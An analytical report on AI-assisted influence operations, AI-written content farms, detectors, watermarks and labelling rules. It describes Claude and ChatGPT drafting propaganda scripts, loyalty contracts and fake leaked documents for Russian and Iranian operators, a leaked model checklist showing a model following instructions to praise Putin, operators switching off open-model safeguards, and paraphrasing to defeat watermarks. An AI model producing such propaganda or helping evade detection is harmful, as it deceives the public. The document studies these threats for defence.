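The only Category Four operation in Anthropic's report used Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. The investigative project All Eyes on Wagner found that the Russian mercenary company Wagner had created and funded the station in 2017. A Russian speaker in Bangui gave Claude a topic and pro-Russian, anti-French talking points, which Claude turned into scripts, briefings and social media posts. The station broadcast this material daily, and Telegram channels and local news outlets spread it further. The operators also planned to get it onto the national broadcaster by offering places on a Russian training course for foreign journalists in exchange for airtime.

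Much of Claude's work there was office work. It wrote employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, scored the staff's articles, and recommended whom to dismiss. The operators also wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them, but it refused.

Four people at Russian state media used Claude roughly as a sub-editor. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova turned Romanian and Moldovan news into Russian articles, which appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and on the news agency RIA Novosti. The former editor also spread invented claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of September 2025. A contractor produced Spanish articles for Sputnik's Latin American service. An employee of a state broadcaster had Claude write captions, headlines and voice-over scripts,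 at least one of which aired.

These people all worked for employers that already had an audience. This is the main difference from GTG-54002, whose operators had a comparable tool and far more articles. Anthropic observes that state media with radio or television had the widest genuine reach.

But this doesn't show that Claude enlarged the audience, since RT would have written captions anyway. Anthropic says that one employee could produce far more with Claude, but it has no before-and-after comparison like the one at DC Weekly, and it could not tell what share of the outlets' output involved Claude. One Sputnik Moldova post had only about 2,000 views on Telegram. Anthropic gives no listener figures for the radio station.

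### A think tank made of copied articles

The operators in OpenAI's cases tried to create the appearance of an established institution. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a website that claimed to be an expert community based in Israel. The site listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. It also published a "sovereignty index" that made Russia look good and Western countries look bad.

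OpenAI checked 36 articles that the site had linked to its experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. One came from the Migration Policy Institute, an American research organisation, and the site credited it to an Australian professor of food science. Other articles seem to be machine translations from a Slavic language. One calls Germany's "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light.

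ChatGPT wrote none of the articles on the site. The operators used it for posts and comments promoting the institute on five platforms, for German posts on a Telegram channel that criticised Ukraine and the EU, and for the logos of a dozen Telegram channels. Its role was smaller than the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* suggests in saying that operators used ChatGPT to build the institute. Copying was still the easiest way to get good academic prose, as it had been for DC Weekly's news before September 2023.

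The promotional posts typically had few views, but the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the operation at the lower end of Category Three.

### False researchers and false reporters

In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian operation. The Russian one targeted Latin America and is the first that OpenAI has rated Category Five, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

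One Russian influence operation used a front called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. Under the false name Mia Clark, the operators hired real researchers in the region and paid them salaries. The researchers apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the center, many of them original research.

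The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. They also used it to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). At least some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

In one report to their superiors, the operators said that in May 2026 they had posed as education officials in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles hate. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. The trick required some knowledge of Polish history and an official-looking email, which people could have written long before ChatGPT.

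OpenAI warns that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so the press stories are better evidence than the operators' own account.

The Iranian operation used seven invented journalists to offer articles on the conflict between the United States and Iran to online publications. ChatGPT improved the articles and drafted the emails to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 such articles at about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The same operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone responded to. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two.

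This is the most informative comparison in any of the company reports, because the people, the model and the general subject were the same and the main difference was the channel. But it has three weaknesses. Category Four means that content has left social media, so an article published by an outlet gets the higher rating almost by definition. An outlet's Facebook followers did not necessarily read a particular article. One of the outlets was the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where users can post without staff review.

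The table compares the AI's part with the human part in each operation.

| Operation | What the AI model wrote | What people wrote or copied | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-54002 | New articles and rewritten news | The reports it rewrote | Two |
| Central African radio | Scripts, posts, staff contracts | Talking points, some staff articles | Four |
| Russian state media | Articles, captions, voice-over scripts | Source material, final editing | None given |
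| International Burke Institute | Promotional posts and comments | Copied academic articles | Three (lower end) |
| Russian front in Latin America | Reports to superiors, fake documents, audio scripts | Research articles | Five |
| Iranian articles | Improvements to articles, emails to editors | Probably the first drafts | Four |
| Iranian comments | Comments in batches | Unknown | Two |

People wrote most of the research published by the highest-rated operation, while GTG-54002, where Claude wrote nearly everything, got one of the lowest ratings. The seven cases suggest that employees, contacts and access to editors matter more to an operation than the number of texts it can generate, but they are too few to establish a rule, and the companies chose them.

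### What 2,646 French articles reveal

Outsiders cannot inspect the evidence behind the company reports. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) instead studied published text, and they released the articles so that others can check their work. They collected 2,646 French articles from 84 websites that imitated news media and belonged to Storm-1516, the Russian campaign behind the stories about Cartier jewellery and Zelensky's yachts. They compared these with 2,385 articles by human journalists, which the French newspaper group SIPA Ouest-France supplied.

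As at DC Weekly, the operators had published some of the model's remarks along with the articles. An article about Jeffrey Epstein ends with a checklist in which the model reported on ten instructions. The instructions included rewriting the source article in French, leaving out the names of other media, condemning Presidents Macron and Zelensky, and writing positively about Putin. Another instruction was to focus on France's economic problems if the source mentioned them. The model wrote that the source did not, but it criticized the economy anyway. Another article in the collection blames Macron's government for worsening a critical economic situation by ignoring thefts of expensive bicycles.

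A program found traces of this kind on 50 of the 84 sites. It flagged 238 articles, or 9% of the total, compared with under 1% at DC Weekly. These percentages are not quite comparable, because 42 of the 238 articles contained stray English phrases. Some of those phrases, such as an invitation to subscribe, could come from ordinary website software. A fairer comparison uses the 115 articles in which the model commented on its task, a little over 4% of the total. Icard and colleagues did not check the program's findings against human judgements, so all these numbers are approximate.

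The articles also differed from real news in ways that fit the checklist. About 11% of their sentences contained quotations, compared with 32% in the French newspapers, as one would expect from a model told not to mention other media. About 10% of the articles shared more than half of their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% of the newspaper articles. The leaked remarks are much better evidence that a model wrote the text. These differences alone would not prove it, because propaganda written by people would probably also quote less than a good newspaper.

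To find out which model it was, the team asked seven models to rewrite every article. The idea is that a model changes less when it rewrites text that a model wrote in the first place. They measured how similar each new version was to the old one:

similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits ÷ length of the longer version)

If it takes 300 edits to turn a text of 1,000 characters into another of the same length, the similarity is 0.70. Three models from Meta's Llama 3 family changed the propaganda less than the newspaper articles, which agrees with an earlier finding by security researchers at Insikt Group. But two models from the French company Mistral's family showed the same pattern, and Mistral's own model showed it most strongly. Google's Gemma changed the propaganda more than the articles. The test had no propaganda by a known model for comparison, so it cannot rule out that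 some models change repetitive text less, whoever wrote it. Overall, the test supports the Llama finding only weakly.

If Insikt Group is right that the operators ran uncensored versions of Llama on their own computers, no AI company could have seen their prompts or closed their accounts.

### Is attention the real limit?

In *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. Their main point was about attention. The web already holds far more misinformation than anyone reads, and a false article has no effect until somebody sees it. Most people see little of it. A small group, often strongly partisan or distrustful of institutions, consumes most of it and can already find as much as it wants. A rough formula makes the argument clearer:

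minds changed = articles × readers per article × share of readers persuaded

AI increases the number of misinformation articles. If people spend no more time reading misinformation than before, ten times as many articles will each have a tenth as many readers on average.

They also argued that better writing would not help propagandists much, because propagandists could already produce convincing material and their audience did not demand high quality. They had similar doubts about personalised messages, which would still have to reach their intended readers, and there was limited evidence that personalisation worked. The large persuasion experiments have since supported their doubts about personalisation.

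GTG-54002 and the Iranian comments fit this view closely, and so do older cases. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reports that none of the first five operations OpenAI exposed, in May 2024, scored above Two on the Breakout Scale. OpenAI later found no meaningful spread for Chinese accounts that attacked American data centres. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) adds that, among the campaigns in OpenAI's October report, those that placed stories in established outlets seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts.

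The argument is weaker on quality. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) starts from the premise that generative AI can improve foreign campaigns as well as enlarge them, while the campaigns' effect on public opinion remains uncertain. The Iranian articles show how better writing can bring attention. An editor is likely to reject an article in clumsy English, whatever it argues, and a propagandist who gets past the editor gains the outlet's readers. According to Bot Mutiny, Darren Linvill, one of the researchers who studied DC Weekly, told NPR that AI had helped the Iranians write text authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. In the formula, better writing raised the number of readers per article, which Simon, Altay and Mercier treated as mostly out of the propagandist's control.

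The argument also fits newcomers better than organisations that already have an audience. A radio station has to fill its airtime every day, and an editor at Sputnik has limited hours to write for a channel that already has subscribers. Labour limits how much they can produce, and AI relaxes that limit. But more propaganda on the same station may not change more minds, since listeners' time is also limited.

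Linvill and his colleague Patrick Warren raise a different objection, that propaganda can work without changing beliefs. Interviewed by Jackson and Hendrix (2026) for *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, they describe their study of 11 false stories that Storm-1516 spread about Zelensky's supposed luxury purchases. Each story had a distinctive word, such as "yacht", that almost nobody had mentioned together with Zelensky before the story appeared. The researchers counted the posts on X that contained both the word and his name, and compared them with all posts about him. On average, a story made up about 8% of the posts about Zelensky in the week after it appeared. Linvill argues that this can influence politicians, who may mistake what people are talking about for what people believe.

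An average of 8% is high for invented stories, and it shows that false stories can spread beyond a small group of believers. But the count includes people who debunked or mocked the stories. The average may also be too high for Storm-1516's stories in general, because the researchers chose well-documented ones, which are more likely to have been noticed.

More importantly, the study supports Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument that attention was the scarce resource. According to Linvill, the Russians usually got their stories into the conversation through influencers, much as marketing companies do. They had to get people's attention, which a language model could not do for them.

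So most operations do seem to be limited more by attention than by text production, though cheap, fluent text helps those that can reach an audience. The cases cannot show how much it helps, because nobody has compared the same operation's readership with and without AI.

### What companies can do, and what they cannot see

An AI company may see an influence operation while the operators are still planning and writing, whereas a social media platform usually discovers it after the posts are already circulating. Anthropic and OpenAI look for suspicious patterns in the use of their models, investigate, and ban the accounts. Anthropic then uses what it has learned to detect similar activity, and shares details with other companies.

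Bans are a mild punishment. The person behind the Bangladeshi operation used 29 Claude accounts and generated at least 300 invented stories. In the Kenyan case, Anthropic found the operator after OpenAI shared a tip about someone returning to OpenAI's platform. Musser's cost estimates also suggested that bans are a mild punishment.

Exposure probably does more damage, and propagandists who use a commercial chatbot for clerical work take a considerable risk of it. OpenAI started with some AI-generated posts and uncovered the whole Burke Institute operation, most of which did not involve ChatGPT. The Russians in the Latin American case described their work to ChatGPT to write reports about it, which revealed tricks that OpenAI might never have connected with them.

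However, each company sees only how its own models are used. Lautman reports that All Eyes on Wagner found invoices showing that Politology, the Russian organisation that Anthropic links to the radio operation, had paid for both ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI writes that its models did not produce the Burke Institute's country reports, but another company's model may have. The human column in the table above could therefore contain some AI text.

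Open-weight models are a bigger gap in AI companies' oversight, because an operator can run them privately. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), published in *The New York Times*, reports that Iran, China and groups in Israel used Chinese open-source models in this way. According to American officials and security researchers, hundreds of AI agents opened fake accounts on several platforms and filled them with false posts, with hardly any human involvement. In most cases the operators had switched off the models' safeguards. The campaigns were crude, but OpenAI and Anthropic could not have stopped them by banning users.

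The reports also cannot show how common such operations are or how well they usually do. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, so the nine operations are not a representative sample. Early bans make operations look less effective than they might have become. The reports also miss operators who avoid attention from AI companies, platforms and journalists, and nobody knows how many of these there are, how skilled they are or how many people they reach.

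Companies also cannot see what happens to a text once a customer has copied it. They then depend on public posts, other companies' data and the operators' own claims, which are often inflated. In the Malaysian case, the operators' software showed millions of views for one official's account, but Anthropic could not verify them.

Independent researchers can fill part of this gap by analyzing posts instead of prompts. In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, Grimme (2026) mixed GPT-written messages into real social media data and tested whether software could find them by combining AI-text detection with patterns of time, topic and user. The software found the planted campaigns. Applied to posts about the 2024 American presidential election, the same method found increasing amounts of AI-generated text and coordinated activity. The method works whichever model wrote the posts,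 including one run on a private computer. However, it depends on detectors that make mistakes, and a group of similar posts could as easily come from enthusiastic supporters using the same chatbot as from a hidden campaign.

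## News sites written by AI for advertising money

A content farm is a website that publishes cheap articles in bulk to earn advertising money. It can profit from a handful of readers per article if the articles cost almost nothing to produce. Content farms used to pay people to write, but many now use language models, and some of their stories are false.

### Counting the sites

NewsGuard, a New York company that rates the reliability of news sites, began counting AI-written ones in May 2023. iTnews' *AI powering clickbait news sites* reported the first count of 49 sites in seven languages, some publishing hundreds of articles a day. By late June the count was 217, according to Euronews (2023). NewsGuard (2026) counted 3,006 sites on 12 March 2026 and said the number was growing by 300 to 500 a month. A later list of the company's reports, which includes some from August 2026, gives 3,749.

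These figures don't fit together well. If 3,749 was up to date at the end of August, the count had grown by only about 135 a month since March. NewsGuard also said that the count had more than doubled in the year before March, an average increase of at least 125 a month. The rate of 300 to 500 may describe a short burst, or the public total may lag behind the company's database.

To make the list, a site has to meet four conditions, which Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, set out:

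- There is clear evidence that AI produces a substantial part of the content.
- There is strong evidence that nobody checks it properly, such as chatbot error messages in the articles.
- An average reader could assume that people write the site.
- The site does not clearly disclose its use of AI.

The March announcement leaves out the condition about human checking. It also introduces a new method, in which software from Pangram Labs finds likely sites and NewsGuard's analysts confirm them. Unlike a search for error messages, the software can find sites whose operators delete those messages, so some of the growth since 2023 probably comes from better detection.

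NewsGuard and Pangram sell the detection service to advertisers and others, so both companies benefit when people worry about content farms. NewsGuard provides its full list of 3,006 sites only on request, which makes the count hard to check. The total also depends on who is counting and what they include. Jordaan (2026) reports in *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* that the French journalist Jean-Marc Manach has found more than 15,000 AI news sites in French alone, most of them run by fewer than 300 operators. Money isn't the motive for every site, since NewsGuard links 358 of those on its list to the Russian campaign Storm-1516.

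### How automated advertising pays for them

Most of these sites get their ads through an advertising network, such as Google's AdSense, rather than directly from advertisers. The owner signs up and leaves a space on each page. When someone opens the page, the network offers the space in an automatic auction. Advertisers' software bids based on data about the visitor, the winning ad appears, and the site gets a share of the price. The advertiser is paying to reach a certain kind of person and may never find out where the ad appeared.

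In *Funding the Next Generation of Content Farms*, Brewster, Fishman and Xu (2023) identified 141 major brands whose ads had appeared on AI-written news sites. Google had placed most of the ads, according to Euronews. The ads keep appearing unless brands exclude such sites, which NewsGuard's product helps them do.

Bulk publishing makes sense because a generated article needs few views to cover its cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site earns $2 per thousand page views. An article that cost one cent to generate would break even after five views, while one that cost $100 to report would need 50,000. Ten thousand generated articles with 20 views each would cost $100 and earn $400. Readers' limited attention, a major obstacle for political operations, therefore matters much less here.

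*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) compared about 10,000 sites whose text was mostly machine-written with nearly 14,000 others. More of the machine-written sites used AdSense (16.9% against 12.1%), but fewer asked for subscriptions or donations (3.1% against 8.6%). The machine-written sites seem to earn advertising money from visitors who come once.

The largest group with a shared owner consisted of 18 sites that sent their advertising income to the same AdSense account. Each site covered one narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to a single invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Together the sites had more than 290,000 articles. Another group of 32 sites had no ads but linked to other websites, whose owners paid a Russian network for the links in order to rise in search results. A site can thus make money without human readers, as long as search engines count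 its links.

### A false story about Coca-Cola

On 28 September 2025 the NFL announced that the Puerto Rican rapper Bad Bunny would perform at the Super Bowl, and some Republican politicians objected. Four days later a website called News247 reported that Coca-Cola's chief executive had threatened to end the company's sponsorship of the event unless the league dropped Bad Bunny. Briceño (2025), in *Coca-Cola doesn’t sponsor the Super Bowl and isn’t pulling money*, found no earlier version of the story. The News247 article had no byline and gave no source for its quotation, and Coca-Cola had not sponsored the Super Bowl since 2018.

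Few people would have found the article on their own, but more than ten Facebook posts repeated its claim and sent readers to lookalike sites that had republished it in the same colours and layout. The claim then spread on X, Instagram and TikTok, where some posts showed people pouring Coca-Cola down the drain. These posts suggest that at least a few people believed the claim, although anyone could stage such a clip.

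*Coca-Cola CEO Did NOT Issue Super Bowl Sponsorship Ultimatum Over Bad Bunny* (Schenk, 2025) showed that the same quotation also circulated under the names of Elon Musk, the US defence secretary Pete Hegseth and the football team owner Art Rooney II. *Elon Musk Did NOT Threaten To End His Super Bowl Sponsorship* (Duke, 2025) traced one Musk version to a Facebook page run from Vietnam. The page linked to a site that published hundreds of stories a day, apparently mass-produced with AI. With only the name changed, the same invented story could attract the fans or enemies of several different people.

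NewsGuard, which gives the site's name as News 24, found ads from Expedia, AT&T, YouTube and other large companies on the article. Nobody has published how many visits the article got or how much its ads earned, so it is unclear whether it made much money. The evidence that a model wrote it is indirect. Briceño points to odd word choices such as "parochialism", but a person could have made those choices too.

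NewsGuard's other example is a weaker case against content farms, because the site involved may have added very little to the false claim's spread. NewsGuard's announcement says that a site called CitizenWatchReport spread a false claim that two US senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine, and that Russian state media then amplified it. But Blachez, who traced the claim for NewsGuard in June 2025 in *Two U.S. Senators Did Not Spend $800K for a One-Night Hotel Stay*, found that it had spread through conservative commentators on X, and she did not mention the site. One commentator's post had 17.8 million views in a day and Musk's repost had 17.3 million, while the post from the Russian state outlet RT had 25,000.

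### Do people visit these sites?

NewsGuard's count gives a site that nobody visits the same weight as one that appears on millions of phones.

Some sites do get a large audience, mostly with help from Google. Brown Brothers Media bought struggling publications, including *Silicon Canals* and *Space Daily*, and filled them with AI articles under the names of invented experts. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that these articles often appeared at the top of Google News' personal recommendations. The company stopped publishing in September 2026 after the investigation, at least for now. Buying old publications helped it reach the audience that GTG-54002's 70 new sites could not, because search engines already treated the old names and their histories as reliable. Jordaan likewise describes Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles, as a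 main target of the French sites.

Evidence from search engines seems contradictory. The marketing firm Graphite found that most AI-generated articles do not appear in Google's results or ChatGPT's answers, according to TechRadar's *The internet is now mostly written by machines, study finds*. But when the researchers He and Govindan entered 10,000 how-to questions into Microsoft's search engine Bing in 2025, 43.8% of the searches returned at least one top-ten result from a mostly machine-written site. Bing ranked these sites almost as high as the others.

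The two findings can both be right, even apart from the difference in search engines. Graphite started with articles and looked for them in search results, while He and Govindan started with questions. If an owner publishes 20,000 articles about eggs and search engines leave 99% of them out of their results, the remaining 200 can still answer a lot of questions about eggs. How-to searches also differ from news searches, where established outlets compete for the top places.

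### How much of the web do models write?

Early studies mostly measured growth. *Machine-Made Media* (Hanley and Durumeric, 2023) ran a detector over more than 15 million articles from about 3,000 news sites. Between January 2022 and May 2023, the number of machine-generated articles rose by more than half on mainstream sites and more than fivefold on misinformation sites. Both counts started low, and the period ended five months after ChatGPT's release. *Echoes of Automation* (2025), which covers more than 40,000 articles up to late 2024, found a tenfold rise in fully generated articles at local outlets. Some of the items its detectors flagged were standard weather forecasts or subscription ads, which computers filled in from templates long before ChatGPT.

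Recent estimates of how much text is AI-generated range from 9% to about half, mainly because the researchers counted different things. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sampled old and new English pages from Common Crawl. Graphite counted only new articles and found that the generated share had stayed at around half since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) examined 186,507 articles from 1,528 newspapers.

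| Study | What it counted | AI-written share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages with no English, August 2026 | 17.0% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Those with a date after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| He and Govindan | English-language sites first archived in January–July 2026 | 20.9% |
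| Graphite | New English articles, early 2025 to March 2026 | About half |
| Russell and colleagues | American newspaper articles, summer 2025 | 9.1% |

The gap between 32.8% and 10% is the most puzzling, since both teams used the same free Pangram detector on Common Crawl snapshots from about a month apart. Bestvater and colleagues, at the Pew Research Center, reported the share of pages that the detector flagged. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which together with unreadable pages make up about 42% of the archive. They also corrected for AI text that the detector misses, since in tests it caught only about 73% of fully generated English text. If the detector flagged none of Pew's short pages, these two steps would raise Pew's 10% to roughly 24%. The rest of the gap probably comes from different cut-offs and from the statistical model.

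Pew Research Center's 35% figure has a different weakness. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, according to its methodology, and those pages may not be typical.

The AI-generated share of all web pages can keep rising towards half while the share of new articles holds steady at half, because the web in 2022 was almost entirely human text. Visokay and colleagues found that the overall share rose by 8.1 percentage points a year from January 2025, compared with 4.6 in the two years before.

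None of these figures measures the share of misleading text. He and Govindan found that many machine-written sites belonged to businesses such as plumbers and clinics, and a plumber's generated page about blocked drains may be accurate. In August 2026, AI text was much rarer on US government pages (5.8%) than on .com pages (29.5%).

AI-generated articles are a more serious problem in newspapers, because readers trust newspapers to check facts. AI use was much more common at papers with a circulation below 100,000 (9.3% of articles) than at larger ones (1.7%). Only 7 of the 200 flagged articles that Russell and colleagues examined by hand disclosed AI use. About 41% of the articles labelled as fully AI-generated contained made-up claims, 8.2 times the rate for human-written ones. The labels came from a detector made by Pangram, whose chief executive is a co-author of the paper, so an outside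 replication would be useful.

### How detectors work

Pangram's detector is a classifier. Its developers train a language model on many texts labeled as human or machine-written, and the model learns which patterns distinguish them. Anyone can see some of these patterns. Pew found that dashes had become about twice as frequent on recent web pages since 2023, and that the frequency of words such as "delve" and "testament" had more than doubled. A classifier can also combine hundreds of patterns that are each too weak for a reader to notice.

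Another kind of detector needs no labelled examples. Binoculars, which both Visokay and colleagues and He and Govindan used, measures how predictable a text is. Models choose likely tokens, so another language model usually finds their text unsurprising and gives it a low average loss. An article about an unusual subject is surprising whoever wrote it, so Binoculars divides by the surprise one would expect at those places in the text:

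score = loss on the actual text ÷ average loss one model expects on another model's predictions

A low score suggests that a machine wrote the text. He and Govindan cite a cut-off of 0.902. Text that appears many times in training data also scores low, and their system wrongly flagged a website that hosts the Bible.

Almasi and Schiønning (2023), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-3 for Synthetic Danish News Generation*, trained GPT-3 on Danish news and mixed its articles with real ones. Readers classified 58.1% of the articles correctly, while a trained classifier got 92.7% right. The classifier probably did better because GPT-3 picked very probable words slightly too often. This doesn't make any single sentence look odd, but a program can measure the difference over a whole article. The comparison favoured the classifier because, unlike the readers, it had been trained on articles from the same model.

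That advantage can disappear when the model changes. In mid-2025, He and Govindan's system recognised nearly all the sites they had made with Wix, a service that builds websites with AI. After Wix overhauled the service in September 2026, the system missed all 67 new sites. The median score had risen from 0.86 to 0.97, well within the human range. The system also missed every site written by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's commercial detector caught every new Wix site, but checking 100,000 sites with it would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. Free tools therefore underestimate the amount of new AI text, and researchers who want better figures depend on a company that sells detection.

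### Why a good detector can be wrong half the time

Suppose a detector catches 95% of generated articles and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. As with human readers, how many of its flags are right depends on how common generated articles are:

share of flags that are right = (0.95 × g) ÷ (0.95 × g + 0.01 × (1 − g))

The proportion of a detector's flags that are correct depends on how many of the articles it checks are AI-generated. If a detector flags 95% of generated articles and 1% of human-written ones, then in a set of 10,000 articles with 1,000 generated, it flags 950 generated articles and 90 human-written ones, so about 91% of its flags are correct. If only 100 of the 10,000 are generated, it flags 95 generated articles and 99 human-written ones, and only about 49% of its flags are correct.

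The false-alarm rate matters most where generated text is rare. The table keeps the detection rate at 95%.

| Human articles wrongly flagged | Flags that are right if 10% are generated | Flags that are right if 1% are generated |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 70% | 18% |
| 1% | 91% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 91% |

The top row is realistic for a free detector on ordinary web pages. Visokay and colleagues set their detector to flag 1% of the human text in standard test collections, then ran it on pages from before 2022, which can contain hardly any AI text. It flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. False alarms tended to cluster by site, so the detector was probably reacting to menus and other text outside the main content. Pangram's commercial detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 pre-2022 pages.

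An outside test put the false-alarm rate of the commercial detector used in the newspaper study at 0.08%. At that rate, fewer than 150 of its roughly 17,000 flags would be wrong. But in the news pages of three leading papers, the detector flagged only 0.7% of articles, so as many as one flag in nine could be a false alarm. The detector can therefore give a sound national estimate even though a flag on one article can be poor evidence that a particular reporter used AI.

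Detection errors fall when a site is judged by 15 of its pages instead of one. In tests by He and Govindan, this cut false alarms from 0.70% to 0.12% and missed sites from 15.2% to 1.5%. The method works for content farms, where one model writes everything, but not for someone accused over a single text. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI. A detector's percentage cannot settle such a case, though dated drafts might.

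### Watermarks

A watermark makes detection easier by changing how the model writes. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, describe a simple version. Before each token, a program uses the previous token and a secret key to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. After "Police said on", for instance, it might favour Monday and Thursday over Tuesday. Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can count the green tokens:

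z = (green tokens − γ × T) ÷ √(T × γ × (1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. If γ is 0.5, a human text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. A text with 130 has a z of 4.2, which would happen by chance less than once in 50,000 human texts. That false-alarm rate is far lower than most detectors achieve, and the test doesn't depend on guessing how models write.

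Watermarks work badly where the model has little choice, as in short answers or code, because changing a token would make the text wrong. But they can work at scale. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri et al., 2024) reports a test of Google DeepMind's system, SynthID-Text, on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, in which users rated watermarked responses about as highly as ordinary ones.

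A content farm could still evade watermark detection fairly easily by having a different model paraphrase the text, which replaces many of the green tokens, or by using an open-weight model without a watermark. The absence of a watermark therefore doesn't show that a person wrote an article.

### Labelling rules in the EU and China

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide text generators to mark the output in a form that machines can detect. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform people about matters of public interest must also disclose its origin, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. These duties began to apply in August 2026, with extra time for existing systems to add the marking. The exception for reviewed text is sensible for a newspaper that uses AI for a first draft, but a content farm can claim it too, since an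 outsider can hardly prove that nobody read an article.

China's rules on labeling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, put more of the burden on platforms. AI services must add a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users about content that is or seems to be AI-generated. Metadata works better for images than for text, because copying an article's text into a new page leaves the metadata behind.

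In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labeling headlines "AI-generated" made participants rate them as less accurate and want to share them less, whether the headlines were true or false, and even when a human had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of the label "false". Participants apparently assumed that AI had done all the work without human supervision.

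Labels seem to do little to make longer arguments less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,600 Americans an AI-written message about a policy. They told some participants that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. Nearly all who saw a label believed it, but the message changed opinions by about the same amount in every group. Chen and colleagues had found the same for chatbots that disclosed they were AI. Readers have little besides the source to judge a headline by, but an argument also gives them reasons, which may seem just as good whoever wrote them.

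The larger problem is that a content farm hiding its use of AI behind invented reporters is unlikely to label its articles voluntarily, while a local paper that obeys a labelling law would lose some trust even when its report is accurate. If readers come to expect labels on AI text, they may also assume that a person wrote any unlabelled article.

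## False claims placed on the web and repeated by chatbots

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared on X in which a supposed former student accused James Talarico of misconduct. Talarico was the Democratic candidate in a close US Senate race. The video was fake and probably made with AI. More than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, before X suspended the account that posted it. The analysis company Graphika and other researchers linked it to Storm-1516, the Russian campaign behind the story about Zelensky's yachts. A fact check published the next day, Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026), reported that the real person whose name the speaker used said he was not the man in the video.

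According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot both repeated the false claim when NewsGuard asked about it almost 24 hours after the video appeared. AI Overview, the summary that Google puts above its search results, also repeated it, although the pages it cited did not mention the matter. Google and Microsoft had announced safeguards for the midterm elections a month earlier.

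In the Council's article, Jessica Brandt argues that chatbots made the claim seem more authoritative by presenting it as an answer, and brought it to a much broader audience than a social media post could reach. The added authority is plausible, because some of the people who asked had probably just seen the video and wanted to check it, and the chatbot's answer looked like independent confirmation. Nobody has published how many people asked a chatbot about Talarico that day, so there are no figures to support her point about the audience.

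### Live retrieval and training

A web page can affect a chatbot's answer through live retrieval or training. In live retrieval, the chatbot searches the web when the user asks a question and copies text from some of the results into the model's prompt before the model answers. A new page can affect answers within hours, and the company running the chatbot can stop this by blocking the site.

A model can learn from a web page during training only if a crawler saves the page and the developer's filters keep it. This process takes months, and the developer cannot simply delete the page from the finished model.

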